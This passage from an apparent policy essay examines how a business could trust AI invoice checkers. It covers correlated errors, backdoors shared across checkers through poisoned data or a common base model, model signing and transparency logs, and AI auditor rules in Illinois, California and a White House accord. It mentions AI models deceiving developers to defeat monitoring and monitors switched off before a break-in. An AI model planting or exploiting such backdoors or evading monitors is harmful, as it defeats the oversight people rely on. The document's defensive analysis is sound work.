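If two leading models are each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4.8% of cases. If one of them is instead paired with a small model that is wrong on 34%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.07, that pair would both be wrong on about 3.6%. These figures use the study's averages, and another task could give a different result.

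The weak checker makes up for its low accuracy by failing on different cases, but it also causes far more disagreements. The two leading models would disagree on about 6% of cases, compared with about 35% for the mixed pair. If the wholesaler has to settle each disagreement herself, she may prefer the two leading models even though they miss slightly more.

### A fault planted in both checkers

The formula is reliable only for mistakes like those in the test. If an attacker has planted the same bank-account backdoor in both checkers, both will miss every invoice that triggers it, even if the wholesaler measured zero correlation on ordinary invoices.

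The measured correlation between judges can fall even as the danger from a shared weakness grows. Hossain and colleagues simulated such a weakness by changing the correct answers to cases that a group of judges tended to get wrong. As they changed more cases, the panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel seemed to be worth six independent judges instead of 3.4.

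Two developers could end up with the same planted fault without conspiring, if both collected the same poisoned pages from the public web or built on the same compromised base model. Before she buys, the wholesaler should ask which base model each checker uses, although she may be unable to verify the supplier's answer.

### The case for a second checker

Even so, a second checker is often well worth having. With ordinary mistakes and a correlation of 0.5, it cuts misses from 10% to 5.5%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a system that rejected an answer if any of four checkers objected, which cut the share of bad answers that got through from 76% to 40%. Every answer needed four checks, and real checkers would probably do worse because the simulated ones had independent blind spots.

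The argument is stronger when the danger is a supplier that wants its own agent to favour it. A rival developer has no reason to make its checker favour that supplier and would probably be pleased to expose the bias. An outside attacker who wants to fool both checkers has to plant a fault in each that the same invoice triggers. The wholesaler can make this harder by choosing the second checker after she has bought the agent and not telling the supplier which one she uses, as Wheeler's tester could with her second compiler.

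The second checker can be an ordinary rule-based tool, which Ghanem argues does not share an AI model's blind spots for the kinds of fault it covers. A short program that compares each invoice's bank account with a list the wholesaler has confirmed by telephone would stop the attacker's invoice even if both AI checkers approved it. The program would not catch an agent that subtly recommends the wrong goods, so she would still need another model or her own judgement for that.

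When two AI checkers approve the same invoice, she should take less assurance from it than a tester takes from two matching compiler files, because the checkers may share a fault or the invoice may be hard for both to judge correctly. If the checkers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and she can read that one invoice instead of inspecting a whole model.

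## Whether AI checkers and their auditors can be logged and removed

The wholesaler can't rebuild her AI checker, but she can ask whether its supplier gave her the same one as everyone else. Website owners now have two protections that don't require them to inspect a certificate authority. Public logs record certificates, and browser makers remove authorities that fail. Logging and removal could in principle also apply to AI checkers and to the firms that audit AI companies.

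### Signing a model

A developer can sign a model much as she would sign any other software. A large model usually consists of many files, some with weights and others with settings. A signing tool hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so anyone who downloads the model can check every file against the signed list. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool can also record signatures in a public append-only log, where a developer can look for signatures she didn't make.

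A valid signature on an AI model, as on other software, doesn't show that nobody tampered with it before it was signed. An intruder at an AI company might get a tampered model signed, as Trivy's attackers did with their malicious version.

Signing also helps only people who have the model files. The wholesaler sends her invoices to the supplier's server and gets verdicts back, so the supplier could publish a signed model and run a different one.

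### Apple's log of server software

Apple faced this problem with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The system isn't an AI checker, and Apple designed it to protect privacy, but it shows how a customer's device can check software on somebody else's machine. Apple's security documentation describes the process:

1. Apple records the hashes of each software release for the servers in a public append-only log.
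2. When a server starts, a security chip inside it measures the software. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hashes and ties them to the server's public key.
3. Before sending a request, the iPhone checks that the attestation comes from a genuine Apple server and that its hashes match a release in the log.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. If not, it sends nothing.

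Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so Apple can't easily direct a particular user's requests to a tampered server.

Apple promises to publish the executables for every release within 90 days of logging it. Since October 2024 researchers have been able to download them, run them on a Mac and check that the log is consistent. They can run only demonstration models in this test environment. Apple has also published the source code of some security components, but outsiders have only executables for most of the system, so they can't rebuild it from source code as Debian's rebuilders do.

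If the process works as described, a user knows that her request went to software that Apple has listed publicly, the same software everyone else gets. She still relies on Apple for the security chip and for the phone that does the checking. Because Apple has up to 90 days to publish the executables, a bad release could do harm before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

### What a log would add for an AI checker

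Suppose the supplier of the wholesaler's checker kept a similar log and released version 6 with a hash beginning 5ad3. A copy altered to approve a crooked bank account for the wholesaler alone would have a different hash. The supplier would have to log that copy too, and outsiders could then ask why version 6 had two hashes. If the supplier didn't log it, her software would refuse to send the invoice. Such a log would also have exposed Trivy's moved tags, because old version numbers began leading to new code.

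But the supplier, or an intruder, could plant the backdoor in the version that every customer gets, and the log would then show only that they all had the same checker. This is risky for the attacker with ordinary software, because any one of thousands of customers may find the hidden code. The risk is smaller with a model, because customers can't read the weights and their ordinary invoices won't trigger the backdoor.

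A log of weights alone would also be incomplete, because the supplier can change a checker's behaviour by rewriting its instructions. Such changes are how the self-editing agents in Roesner and Kohno's study went wrong. The log would therefore have to include instructions, but it could not include whatever the checker looks up while it works, such as the opinions of Elon Musk that Grok 4 consulted.

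Logging an AI checker's verdicts would help less than logging certificates does. Google could recognise a false certificate at once because it knew which ones it had ordered. Nobody could identify a wrongly approved invoice from a public list of hashes, and few firms would publish the invoices.

Even so, logging the software is worthwhile. An auditor who examines version 6 can be confident that her findings apply to what customers are using. If version 6 later turns out to be compromised, customers can find out whether and when they used it.

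### Who could remove a checker

Browser makers could remove DigiNotar because their own software checked every certificate. No company is in a similar position with AI checkers, so if a popular one were compromised, each customer would have to find out and switch it off.

The most plausible candidates are companies whose software already acts on a checker's verdicts. The maker of the wholesaler's accounting program, for example, could keep a list of five accepted checkers and have the program block payment of any invoice without a signed approval. If one approval were enough, an attacker would need to fool only the weakest checker, as with certificate authorities. Requiring two approvals would mean the attacker had to fool two checkers, and the maker could drop a failed one without stopping anybody's payments.

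Some makers of business software also sell AI, and might be slow to remove their own checker or quick to remove a rival's. Several checkers on the list might run on the same base model. If that model were compromised, the software maker would have to remove most of the list at once, and would probably hesitate, as browser makers did over Symantec.

The maker would also need evidence. Google built its case against Symantec on public information and Symantec's own disclosures. Comparable evidence about AI checkers would have to come mainly from audits and incident reports. Two American states and the White House have recently set out rules or promises about such audits and reports, but these all concern AI developers and their human auditors, not the software that the wholesaler buys.

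### Rules for auditors in Illinois, California and the White House accord

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What others learn after a failure | Who can disqualify the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The state gets incident reports; the public gets a redacted yearly audit | The law names nobody | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
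| California AB 1405 | The law doesn't specify, but the audited company may pay | The audited company gets the report; the law doesn't require publication | A state agency, or for accountants their own board | Signed on 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Use is voluntary, and the assessed company may pay | The law sets no special duty after a failure | The same state agency | Signed on 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
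| White House accord | Each company | The company's board committee gets the auditor's reports | The accord names nobody | Signed on 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor assesses whether the developer obeys the Act and follows its own published plan for catastrophic risks. That plan must cover the risk of a model evading the developer's oversight, so an audit can cover the AI monitors inside the company. It won't cover an invoice checker, because the Act counts a risk as catastrophic only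 if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Outsiders will learn more from these audits than they did from PwC's one-page certificate for DigiNotar. Each audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the information she reviewed and any material departures from the rules, and the developer has 30 days to publish it. But the developer redacts the report, and it may bar the auditor from copying documents or even taking notes.

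Illinois also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. By comparison, DigiNotar kept quiet about its breach for 40 days. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. However, the reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the yearly public summary will contain only anonymised totals, so an accounting company could not use it to decide which checker to drop.

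While the Illinois bill was in committee, the state's Senate Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing he saw would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added details about who may do the work. The final text requires demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, which should exclude most people. But nobody checks an auditor's competence in advance. If the audit is bad, the developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue.

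California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws after 1 January 2029 to register. Auditors register by paying a fee and supplying information about their business, methods and qualifications. The state must add a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the Government Operations Agency can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The law doesn't require the agency to publish complaints. Complaints against licensed accountants go to their profession's regulator, the California Board of Accountancy, which would therefore handle complaints about a firm like PwC.

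AB 1405 also bars auditors from judging their own work. A company that had built an AI monitor for a developer could not conduct a covered audit of that monitor. Every report must also state what the auditor didn't examine and where they lacked access. Such a statement would have helped anyone reading DigiNotar's certificate.

SB 813 comes closest to a root store. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. It has to consider misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that reasonably puts a verifier's integrity or competence in doubt. This gives the agency discretion similar to Google's over certificate authorities. But AI companies don't have to use a designated verifier, whereas a website that loses its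 certificate authority has to find another.

The White House accord is a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it. It commits each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Such an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were off in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

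The accord specifies neither a common testing method nor a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed it had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

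### Whether auditors will repeat the certificate market

These arrangements may well reproduce the certificate market's incentives. A developer wants a clean report from a respected auditor, and its customers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, but an auditor also wants next year's contract. If she charges $2 million a year and expects to keep the client for ten years, a harsh report could cost her far more than one year's fee. She may also be tempted to take a job with the client. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from doing so for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version bars it only during the audit.

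An independent evaluator may also depend on the developer for resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the attackers. An evaluator that needs free credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer that provides them, and its AI tools may share the faults it is looking for. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

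TechNet, an industry trade group, raised a different worry when it told Illinois legislators that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations". That is partly right. Anyone could see that Fina had issued a certificate for an address it didn't control, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether an AI monitor is good enough. Auditors will therefore be harder to remove fairly than certificate authorities were, and a weak auditor will more easily defend its work.

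Supporters of the new rules can reply that website owners in 2011 had no registry of auditors, no misconduct reports and no ban on fees tied to results. Liability could also make lenient audits less useful to developers, because under SB 813 a court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a flexible framework for ensuring that verifiers have the right expertise. Evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic plans, would see its monitors in daily use, not just during a yearly visit.

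These are real improvements, but auditors still face little liability. Illinois gives injured people no right to sue under its Act, and the Act's fines don't apply to auditors. Embedded evaluators will probably learn more than yearly auditors, but a company that invites them voluntarily can ask them to leave. The registry will help only if the agency investigates complaints and removes auditors who deserve it, and it has until 2029 to start.

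All four arrangements let the company under audit choose its auditor. Taking that choice away would do more to change the incentives than any of these measures. Illinois already has a way to pay for this, because the Act makes large developers share the cost of running the law through fees to the state. Legislators could add the cost of audits to those fees and let the state assign the auditors.
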